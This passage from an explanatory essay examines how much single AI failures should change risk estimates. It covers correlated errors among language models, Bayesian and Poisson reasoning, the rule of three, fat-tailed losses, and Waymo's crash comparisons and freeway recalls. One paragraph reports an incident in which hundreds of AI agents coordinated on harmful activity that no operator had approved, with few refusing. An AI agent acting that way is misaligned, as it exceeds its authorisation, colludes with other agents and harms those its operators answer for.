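A later experiment found less evidence of the effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. For each participant, the tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, either all among the simplest or all among the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. They averaged 23 cents after errors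 on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which were not significantly different. However, errors on easy diagrams lowered expectations of AI performance significantly more on a survey measure. The experiment was designed to detect differences in bids of about five cents, so a smaller effect remains possible. Participants also saw ten results and a summary, a far fuller record than one news story provides.

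People can also apply a lesson too widely and still react too weakly to new evidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed between tasks. For every ten points higher that someone rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. Yet within each task, people changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would require. If the results justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 70%, a typical participant would lower it to about 75%. This counts against the idea that people generally overreact to AI errors, but the participants saw a steady run of ordinary successes and failures, with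 no errors of the kind that make the news.

### What copies have in common

Whether people generalise too much from one failure depends on how alike the systems are. Human drivers learn separately, so a few drivers misreading a lane closure is weak evidence about others and would not justify retraining thousands of them. Robotaxis with the same software will probably respond to the same lane closure in much the same way. Waymo's recall after its cars entered construction zones in the spring covered nearly 4,000 vehicles.

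One copy of an AI system failing is good evidence that the other copies have the same fault. It is weaker evidence about how often they will fail, which depends on how often they meet the conditions that trigger the fault. The inference is weaker still for chatbots, because the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and companies add their own instructions and safeguards. If all the cars in a self-driving fleet run the same software, someone who counts one car's error against the whole fleet should also count the fleet's uneventful miles in each car's favour.

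Shared faults matter most when many copies of an AI system act at once. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused to take part. If the agents had been as varied as several hundred employees, more would probably have objected.

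Models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than their separate origins suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. Having the same developer raised agreement by only two to seven percentage points, and more accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

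These figures measure how often two models fail in the same way when both fail, not the chance that one fails because another has. Random picking is also a weak baseline, because people who write exam questions choose wrong answers that look right, and human candidates fall for the same ones. Kim and colleagues cite a comparison with humans by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. The participants who thought of algorithms as a uniform group may have been partly right about language models.

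Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, ranked by a randomly chosen model. If 20 firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75²⁰). With the language models, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been weak candidates whom any sensible ranking would reject. But if one model ranks a strong applicant too low, a different model at the next firm may do the same.

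Tieman and Markou looked for a better predictor of shared faults than which company made a model. They measured how differently 38 models construct their responses by testing how well two models' texts compress together, which indicates common structure. Pairs that differed more gave the same wrong answer less often in all ten families of tests, although the relationship was modest (an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for the models' ability and the similarity of their answers' meaning). When groups of five models voted on answers, groups chosen for these differences made about a tenth fewer errors than other equally capable groups. Both this work and the leaderboard comparison used questions with one correct answer. Neither tested whether models from different companies would respond in the same harmful way to a suicidal user, and neither is evidence about whether a chatbot's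 failure predicts a robotaxi's.

The participants who judged Kentucky's algorithm by Arkansas's did not know whether the two had anything in common. If Kentucky had bought the same software from the same supplier, their rating of 5.32 out of 7 might have been too low. If it had written its own program from its own rules, they could have learned little more from the Arkansas case than that benefit calculations can go wrong. News reports seldom include this information, so readers usually cannot tell how far to generalise.

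## How much one failure should change a probability estimate

Even when we know which systems share a fault, we still have to work out how much more likely another failure has become. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this, but the answer depends heavily on what someone believed beforehand. The same crash can reasonably leave one person's estimate almost unchanged and raise another's tenfold.

### Odds before and after

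Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. To compare two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, multiply the odds between them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the event was under H₁ divided by how probable it was under H₂:

odds after = odds before × P(event | H₁) / P(event | H₂)

An event favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it was more probable under that hypothesis. If it was equally probable under both, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however terrible the event was.

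The essayist Scott Alexander worked an example in 2024, in an essay arguing that people learn too much from dramatic events. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories about pandemics caused by laboratory leaks. On one theory the chance of such a pandemic is 33% per decade, and on the other it is 10%. If one then happens, the likelihood ratio is 3.3, so the theories now have probabilities of about 77% and 23%. The forecast for the next decade is the average of the two theories, weighted by their probabilities:

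before: 0.50 × 33% + 0.50 × 10% = 21.5%

after: 0.77 × 33% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 27.7%

Alexander rounds slightly differently and gets 27.5%. A decade without a leak would have lowered the forecast to about 20%.

The forecast moves by only six points because neither theory put the chance above 33%. An event reweights each candidate probability in proportion to its size, so the forecast rises by the variance of the candidates divided by their average, which here is 0.0132 / 0.215, or about 0.06. People whose candidate probabilities are close together should therefore barely react. If Alexander's reasoner had also given a 5% chance to a third theory, that the probability of a leak is 80% per decade, and split the rest evenly between the original two, a leak would have raised the forecast from 24% to 36%. That increase is about twice the original one because of a theory that seemed unlikely at the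 start.

### The case for small updates, and its exceptions

Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at a 27.5% risk should probably ban it at 20% too, so whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory should make little difference to the policy. He applies the same reasoning to events that have happened many times. There have been more than a hundred mass shootings in the United States, so one more adds almost no information about who commits them. If a tenth of a community of 10,000 people have harassed someone, learning of one harasser should not change anybody's opinion of the community.

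He also warns that lessons drawn from single cases contradict each other. After the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, critics told the effective altruism movement, which had been close to its founder, to denounce deceptive chief executives early and insist on strong boards. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, critics told the movement to make no accusation without firm proof and be wary of strong boards. A group that fully adopts each lesson in turn will alternate between opposite mistakes.

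Alexander allows several exceptions. An event may show that the model behind the estimate was wrong, as when investigators find that an unknown group carried out an attack and has just taken up terrorism. It may be something people had thought practically impossible. Or it may reveal a lasting trait, as when a spouse cheats at the first opportunity and can be expected to cheat again.

In *How Not To Think Like A Bayesian Rationalist*, the statistician Briggs attacks the essay, arguing that a disaster is never "one extra data point". Investigators learn hundreds of things about it and revise their definitions, background assumptions and even the hypothesis as they do. Briggs argues that most people asked in 2019 about the chance of a leak should have answered that they had no idea. The piece is a polemic and offers no better estimate, but the objection is sound. Bayes' rule can handle any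 amount of detail about an event, but it cannot assign a probability to a hypothesis that nobody had formulated.

Some of Alexander's readers objected that events also change the rate of later ones. A notorious school shooting may inspire imitators, and passengers learn to fight back after a hijacking that ends in mass murder. If terrorism continued at its old rate after 2001, as Alexander says, the attacks may have revealed little, or the response to them may have held the rate down.

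For AI, the argument for small updates works best where there is a long record. California's regulator has years of collision reports, so one more minor collision should hardly change anyone's estimate. In much of the rest of AI, the exceptions apply. Suppose someone was 90% sure that Waymo's June update had stopped its cars from entering freeway construction zones. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the chance of at least one entry over the next four months was 2% if the update had worked and 60% if it had not. The entries at Burlingame would cut that person's confidence in the update from 90% to 23%, and raise the forecast of another entry in the following four months, under the same conditions, from 8% to 47%. The change is this large because at least one entry was thirty times as likely if the update had not worked.

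The exception for lasting traits also applies, but only until somebody changes the software.

With a new kind of system, such as an AI agent that can move a company's money, there may be no track record, and experts' risk estimates may differ enormously. Estimates can differ widely even after decades of experience, as they do for nuclear power. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, compare two estimates for a fleet of 400 reactors. Past events suggest a major accident every 25 years, while engineering models suggest one every 2,500 years. The chance of an accident within a decade is about 33% on the first estimate and 0.4% on the second, a likelihood ratio of 83. Someone who initially favoured the engineering estimate by ten to one would, after one accident in that decade, favour the estimate based on past events by about eight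 to one.

### Updating a rate from a handful of failures

A rate can take any value, so a comparison of two candidates is only a start. For rare events over a known amount of use, statisticians usually begin with the *Poisson distribution*. Suppose a system fails at an average rate of λ per unit of exposure, and people use it for E units. Cut that use into n thin slices, each with a chance of λE/n of containing a failure. The chance that every slice is free of failures is (1 − λE/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λE) as the slices get thinner. Counting the ways that y slices can contain a failure gives the general formula:

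P(y failures) = (λE)^y × e^(−λE) / y!

The rate that makes the observed count most probable is y/E, the number of failures divided by the exposure.

The formula helps to avoid the common mistake of treating an expected number of accidents as a probability. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) gives an example from a French newspaper. Two months after the 2011 disaster, an engineer and an economist declared a nuclear accident in Europe within thirty years a certainty. They had divided four reactor explosions, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, by 14,000 reactor-years of operation, then multiplied by 143 European reactors and 30 years to get 1.22 expected accidents. The Poisson chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.22), or about 70%. The formula assumes that failures are independent, but the three explosions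 at Fukushima had a common cause. If they count as one event, the expected number halves and the chance falls to about 46%.

To include what people believed beforehand, statisticians often describe their uncertainty about λ with a *gamma distribution*, which has two parameters, a and b. Bayes' rule then requires only a multiplication. Leaving out constants:

prior: λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

probability of the data: λ^y × e^(−λE)

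product: λ^(a+y−1) × e^(−(b+E)λ)

The product is another gamma distribution, with *a* + *y* in place of *a* and *b* + *E* in place of *b*. The prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *b* units of use, and the new estimate of the rate is (*a* + *y*)/(*b* + *E*).

One more failure multiplies the estimate by (a + 1)/a if the added exposure is negligible, where a now includes all earlier failures. If a is equivalent to 100 failures, the estimate rises by 1%, and if a is equivalent to one, it doubles. If a is 0.1, because someone strongly expected a low rate but had little evidence for it, the estimate becomes 11 times as large. Alexander's example of mass shootings has a high a, so one more changes the estimate very little, while a new AI system's first serious failure has a low a and can change it a lot.

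The choice of model can matter even more. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used a list of ten core meltdowns since 1959 to estimate how much Fukushima, counted as a single accident, raised the meltdown rate under four sets of assumptions.

| Assumption about the rate | Meltdowns per million reactor-years, before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 618 | 667 | 8% |
| Constant, with a prior from a US safety study | 407 | 439 | 8% |
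| Changing steadily over time | 9.7 | 32 | about 3-fold |
| Drifting, with recent years counting for more | 44 | 1,954 | about 44-fold |

The first two models treat a reactor from 1960 and one from 2010 as equally dangerous, so Fukushima only adds a tenth accident to a long record. The third allows for safety improvements, which makes a new accident more surprising. In the fourth, the weight of past experience shrinks by almost a fifth each year. By 2011 the previous meltdown, in 1989, had about 1% of its original weight, so past failures barely counted and a new one had an enormous effect on the estimate.

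Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the fourth model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that accidents are independent. They also find the jump plausible, since Fukushima's operator and regulator had ignored evidence about tsunamis, and other countries may have similar weaknesses. But ten accidents are very little evidence for choosing between models, and the tenfold increase in the paper's abstract does not match its own estimates. Deciding how much weight to give old data is even harder for AI, because developers change their software far more often than utilities replace reactors. If an estimate keeps all the old data, experience from systems that no longer exist dilutes the effect of a new failure, but if it drops old data quickly, it falls too far during quiet periods and rises too far after each failure.

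### When nothing has gone wrong yet

If a system has never failed, y/E gives a rate of zero, which is hard to believe of anything new. A better question is how high the rate could be without making the clean record surprising. If each use has a probability p of failure, the chance of n uses without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n, because any higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. This *rule of three* comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a disaster can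 rule out, at the 95% level, only a risk above about 3%.

The research organisation RAND applied the same logic to driverless cars in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the result as 275 million miles without a failure:

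3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

At the time, according to a RAND statement by Paddock that Fortune (2016) quoted, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. A perfect record over that distance would have been compatible with a death rate 200 times the benchmark. (Waymo alone had reported 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026.)

One death adds about 160 million miles to the distance the cars must drive to show that they are no worse than human drivers, though it doesn't prove that they are worse. The chance of seeing at most one death when m are expected is e^(−m) × (1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is about 4.74. To pass the same test, the cars would then need to drive about 435 million miles with only one death.

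Showing that the cars are 20% better would take far more driving, 5 billion miles by RAND's estimate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this and similar estimates from Mobileye and Volvo used the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. The objection does not apply to the 275 million figure, which does not depend on that distribution. In an email exchange among safety engineers, Koopman called the RAND paper dated and saw several threats to the validity of such calculations. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, was disappointed that the RAND paper overlooked two earlier aerospace papers. A basic limit of the calculation is that it treats all miles as alike, even if the software or the roads change halfway through.

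People also misuse the rule by treating its upper limit as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the overestimate grows when analysts combine several risks. If each of ten components has worked 1,000 times without failing, each has an upper limit of 0.3%. Adding these gives 3%, although it is very unlikely that all ten risks are at their limits. Treating the limit as an estimate can also make a new treatment with no deaths in 100 patients look worse than an old one with two deaths in 100, if the new one is assigned its upper limit of 3% and the old one its observed rate of 2%.

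A Bayesian estimate avoids that mismatch but needs a prior, and with no failures the prior largely determines the result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors conflict with one another. In the gamma formula with b set to zero, a = 1 gives an estimated rate of 1/E after no failures, while a = 0.5 gives half that. The first failure would double the first estimate and triple the second. The paper recommends using any relevant knowledge and says it is better to be "candid than conservative", because deliberately cautious figures can distort later decisions. For an AI system, that knowledge might include its predecessor's record or how often a human reviewer catches its mistakes.

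### Hearing about a failure

The calculations so far assume that every failure is counted. A member of the public usually learns only that a failure made the news, and should then update on how likely that news report would be under each hypothesis.

If a chatbot holds a billion conversations a week and does serious harm in one per million, and one in five hundred of those harms reaches the news, there will be about 104 reports a year. A chatbot ten times safer, with the same use and coverage, would produce about ten. The chance of at least one report in a year is practically 100% for the first and 99.997% for the second, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.00003. Hearing of one case therefore barely helps to tell the two apart.

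By contrast, in a small trial where researchers check all 10,000 conversations, the dangerous chatbot has about a 1% chance of doing serious harm and the safer one about 0.1%. A single serious harm would therefore shift the odds tenfold towards the dangerous one.

The number of news reports could also distinguish the two chatbots, since a hundred stories a year would be very unlikely for the safer one. But this works only if someone knows what share of harms reaches the news. The details of a case can be more informative than the fact that it happened. If a transcript shows that the chatbot ignored forty explicit statements of suicidal intent, it helps to compare how likely that would be with working safeguards and without them.

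The estimate should change even less when it is uncertain whether the event happened as described. Someone who gave a 50% chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would end up halfway between Alexander's two forecasts, at about 24%. The same reasoning applies when a chatbot's role in a death is disputed.

### Fat tails

A failure rate doesn't measure how large the failures are. When the distribution of losses has a *fat tail*, a few extreme events account for much of the total, so a system that rarely fails can still have a high expected loss. Suppose one trading system loses $1,000 a thousand times a year, and another has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion and otherwise loses nothing. The first looks unreliable but loses $1 million a year, while the second has an expected loss of $10 million a year and about a 90% chance of losing nothing in its first ten years.

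If a $1 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $10 million a year. The average loss observed over ten years would be zero if no disaster happened and $100 million a year, ten times too high, if one did. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without a disaster to rule out a 1% annual chance with 95% confidence.

A single disaster can produce a misleading probability estimate if its loss is treated as the expected loss, as in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026). The paper defines expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the average severity of the harm. It applies this formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. Taking the probability of harm as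 0.9 and the severity as $500 million, it concludes that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. But the formula requires the average loss over all deployments that could have failed, and $440 million was the loss from one that did. If one deployment in a thousand failed like this, the expected loss would be $450,000 per deployment, and Knight Capital could still have lost $440 million. The paper also estimates that better oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83%. This estimate is more reliable because the probability of failure cancels out, but it still depends on the assumption that oversight would have reduced the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.15.

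Terrorism provides more data, with 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. The September 11 attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest, and many analysts treated them as an outlier. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) tested this by removing September 11 from the data and repeatedly drawing random samples from the rest. They fitted a curve to the largest attacks in each sample and calculated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 over the whole period. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, so the attack was not an outlier.

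This partly supports Alexander, who uses the same example to suggest that a sensible forecaster would already have expected an enormous attack about once in fifty years. The estimates imply a lower rate, roughly once in 90 to 340 years at that period's average pace. A forecaster who assumed one every fifty years would have been right to expect such an attack eventually, but too confident that it would come soon.

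A range this wide is typical of fat tails, because the total depends most on the largest events, and there are always fewest of those to estimate it from. One curve that fitted the attacks was a *power law*, in which the chance of an event at least k times as large as some threshold is k^(−(α−1)). For attacks that killed ten or more people, α was about 2.4. On that curve, about one in 630 such attacks kills a thousand people or more, but these attacks account for 16% of the expected deaths. Within α's margin of error of 0.1, that share ranges from 10% to 25%. Clauset and Woodard also could not tell statistically whether a power law fitted better than two other curves.

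AI has no comparable record of large disasters. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) borrows Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's examples include crop failures caused by systems that manage farming, and drug-discovery tools repurposed to design chemical weapons. He expects such harms to come from AI interacting with organisations and markets, so they are hard to foresee from one system's behaviour. Many are "unknown unknowns", so analysts have no prior probability to update using Bayes' rule.

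Kolt therefore wants regulators to give worst outcomes more weight than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does. He draws on Sunstein's defence of the *maximin* principle, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein considers it a poor guide to most policy, but useful when nobody can assign probabilities to catastrophic risks. Kolt still wants regulators to consider the drawbacks of restrictions, which can delay useful AI, including tools that would make other systems safer.

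Deciding when probabilities are truly unavailable is difficult. Regulators who apply maximin to every disaster they can imagine will base policy on the most lurid scenario, but if they wait for a reliable estimate of the risk of extreme events, they may wait for centuries. Alexander thinks people should commit to a rough frequency anyway, and criticises those who dismiss a disaster as science fiction because it has never happened. He estimates that terrorists will carry out a successful nuclear attack once every century or two, and hopes that he would not change any of his beliefs if one happened tomorrow. Any precautions that such a risk justifies would have been justified before the attack.

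## Counting use as well as harm: robotaxis and chatbots

A failure rate depends on the denominator as much as on the number of failures. Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones thirteen times in April and May 2026. That is one entry per 21 million miles, based on the 271.3 million miles the company's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June. If 5 million of those miles were on freeways (an invented figure), the rate would be one entry per 385,000 freeway miles. If the cars had passed 650 active freeway closures (also invented), they would have entered one in fifty. Only this last rate, which counts entries per closure, is much use to a road crew.

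### Turning a worry into a countable question

Mengesha and colleagues recommend settling the question before collecting any numbers. Their template, called SORT, has four parts: a *subject* (who or what is at risk), an *opportunity* (what exposes them to the harm), a *risk event* (the harm to count) and a *timeframe*. They adapted it from a template that doctors use to frame clinical questions. For Waymo, one could ask how many driverless cars that approach an active freeway closure enter it each month, or how many driverless cars on city streets have a crash that injures someone each year. Both questions are reasonable, but a good answer to one is very little help in answering the other.

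The available evidence also differs between questions. Mengesha and colleagues prefer direct measurement, then estimates pieced together from partial sources, then expert judgement. They recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. The question about city streets has good data because companies have to report robotaxi crashes to federal regulators. Waymo has not published how many freeway closures its cars have passed, so an outsider probably couldn't answer the question about freeway closures.

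Any case belongs to many groups, each with its own failure rate. A Waymo approaching Burlingame on 5 November was a driverless car, a car on a freeway, a car near roadworks and a car whose software Waymo had updated in June. Statisticians and philosophers call the choice between these groups the *reference class problem*, and no formula solves it. A narrow group resembles the case more closely but offers less data, and the narrowest group contains only the case itself. A common compromise is to narrow the group only by features that probably affect the risk, such as roadworks or the software version, and to ignore others, such as the car's colour.

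Waymo mostly pools the miles driven on all its software versions, because splitting them up would reduce statistical power. That is reasonable, but pooling can hide a temporary fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers software that Waymo released from 20 August 2025 and replaced on 5 November. During that period, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. A fault that lasted eleven weeks would barely change an average over every mile since the service began.

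### Robotaxis against human drivers

Two comparisons dominate arguments about robotaxi safety. Waymo published one in September 2026, covering its driverless miles up to the end of June. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, released the other, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, in July 2026. Smart Cities Dive reported the IIHS rates per million miles.

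| Source and period | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with federal regulators, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Some correction is clearly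 right, but this one is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary from place to place.

The size of the reduction also depends on how badly local humans drive. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports a 71% reduction in Phoenix and a 90% reduction in San Francisco. If the company expanded mainly into places with safer drivers, its overall reduction would shrink even if its cars got no worse.

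The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, even with so few crashes. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of three extends to about nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85%. A strong objection to the figure would therefore have to challenge the comparison with human drivers rather than the sample size.

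The "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so these results do not mean that nobody has died. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, there would be about three deaths over 271 million miles, so few that chance could mask a large difference in either direction. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so the comparison would not include a death in a collision that a Waymo caused between two other cars.

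Waymo said when it announced the figures that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, but its safety page gives 841 as the number of injury-causing crashes avoided. The company calculated that number by assuming that average human drivers would otherwise have driven every mile, though some passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home. Injury crashes would still have fallen overall if more than about 18% of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, since 0.67 divided by 3.77 is 0.18. The claim that Waymo has prevented injuries is therefore much better supported than the figure of 841.

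Some critics object to comparing robotaxis with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported the IIHS results under a headline that called the human bar "way too low". Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It does cite a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than the newest ones. Restricting the comparison to newer cars therefore made little difference, though restricting it to sober drivers might make more.

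MIT researcher Bryan Reimer accepts comparison with human drivers as a starting point but told Sataua that an expanding service has "gotta be magnitudes safer". Crash data cannot settle that judgement about what the public should demand. Someone who cares only about total injuries should welcome any car that is safer than the driver it replaces.

### The insurers' count

To make human and robotaxi crash records comparable, Waymo adjusts the human figures upwards, while IIHS trimmed the robotaxi figures. IIHS researchers started with the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of redundant records, then dropped cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened.

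That left 736 crashes, and the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag went off, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. About 22% of the crashes met this standard. Waymos driving without a human were involved in 64 of these, over roughly 50 million miles.

At the human rate, the same distance would have produced about 203 crashes. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 driverless Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they counted. Their judgement calls about which crashes to count could therefore change the 68% reduction but probably not reverse it. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction is between about 60% and 76%.

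The results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, the city where Waymo's own injury figures show the greatest advantage. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable may explain the San Francisco result. This would also explain why IIHS and Waymo agree on injuries, with reductions of 81% and 82%, because identifying an injury takes less judgement than deciding whether minor damage is reportable.

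The IIHS findings agree with Waymo's but are not fully independent of them, because IIHS did its own analysis using crash reports that Waymo had filed and mileage that Waymo supplied. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, whose vehicles were involved in 50 reportable crashes. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

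### A good average and a bad exception

Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices. He welcomed the IIHS study as a reason to judge robotaxis on millions of miles of data instead of "overreactions caused by a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. His argument is good for crashes on city streets, but the study ended in 2024, before Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Waymo's own comparison uses a human benchmark that excludes freeways.

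Both comparisons also count only crashes. A car that drives through a closed construction zone without hitting anything adds miles but no crash, so the near miss slightly lowers the company's crash rate if those miles are included.

Even a comparison that included freeways could hide the problem, because an overall rate weights each condition by how often it occurs:

overall rate = (share of miles in condition 1 × rate in condition 1) + (share in condition 2 × rate in condition 2) + …

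Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, 100,000 of them near freeway roadworks. The sums below use invented rates for the roadworks and Waymo's figures for everywhere else.

| | Miles | Fleet's injury crashes per million miles | Fleet's crashes | Human crashes per million miles | Human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near freeway roadworks | 0.1 million | 30 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Everywhere else | 99.9 million | 0.67 | 66.9 | 3.77 | 376.6 |
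| Total | 100 million | 0.70 | 69.9 | 3.77 | 377.2 |

This fleet has 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but near roadworks it is five times as dangerous as they are. Fixing the fault completely would improve the overall reduction by less than a percentage point, which could easily be too small to distinguish from random variation. The average is accurate and may be the most useful number for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but it is much less useful to a regulator deciding whether the cars should drive past road crews at freeway speed.

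The risks and benefits also fall on different people. Passengers and pedestrians in cities gain from the low average risk, while the risk at roadworks falls largely on the people working there. Fewer crashes at city junctions do not protect those workers. An average over all miles lets gains for one group offset risks to the other. A SORT question that names the workers as its subject keeps their risk separate.

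Roadworks are one of several such conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May, concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for water they could not safely cross in flooded lanes on faster roads. Floods, school buses and freeway closures make up a small part of any fleet's driving. Human drivers rarely meet them either, but most recognise a line of cones even if they haven't seen the closure before.

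Taking Waymo off freeways could still do more harm than good. Some passengers will switch to human-driven cars, and others will take longer robotaxi trips on surface streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians. If Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is as large on open freeways as it is in cities, these substitutions could cause more injuries than the order prevents at roadworks. Neither Waymo nor its critics can do that calculation without a published comparison for freeways. The regulator had to act on the evidence it had, a list of construction zones that the cars had entered.

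### When the failure comes back

Waymo returned its cars to freeways twice in 2026 after construction-zone entries, and both times more entries followed. The first return came after the April entries in Phoenix and ended with the Bay Area entries in May. The second came after the recall of 3,871 vehicles and began on 25 June, according to Waymo's amended filing with NHTSA. Freeway rides for passengers resumed gradually from late July, according to Sataua. The second return ended in November with the Burlingame entries and the order in which the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety".

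On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning people directing traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported on 28 November that cars had entered closed lanes eleven times and were still off freeways. According to KQED, the DMV has said that its order will remain until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

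The lack of a finished remedy is not damning in itself. Waymo also described the fix only in general terms when it first filed the previous recall, on 17 June, and it added the details two weeks later.

A repeated failure is informative partly because we can learn from it without knowing how much the system was used. Each time Waymo sent its cars back to freeways, it was in effect predicting that they could handle roadworks well enough, and both times the prediction failed within months. The average crash rate has no bearing on this, because Waymo was predicting that a particular fault was under control.

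A recurrence shows that a fix didn't eliminate a failure, but not whether it made the failure less common. Suppose the old software would have led cars into ten separate closures a month, and the update prevented 90% of those entries. Even after this large improvement, we would expect four entries over four months, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−4), or 98%. The Burlingame entries therefore leave open whether the June update had reduced the problem.

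To find out whether the update helped, an investigator would need to know how many closures the cars passed before and after it. If all eleven entries in the second recall came after June, the raw counts are thirteen before and eleven after. That could mean a big improvement if freeway driving had grown severalfold, or almost none if it had not. The investigator would also have to allow for cars failing together, since the thirteen spring entries happened on only three dates.

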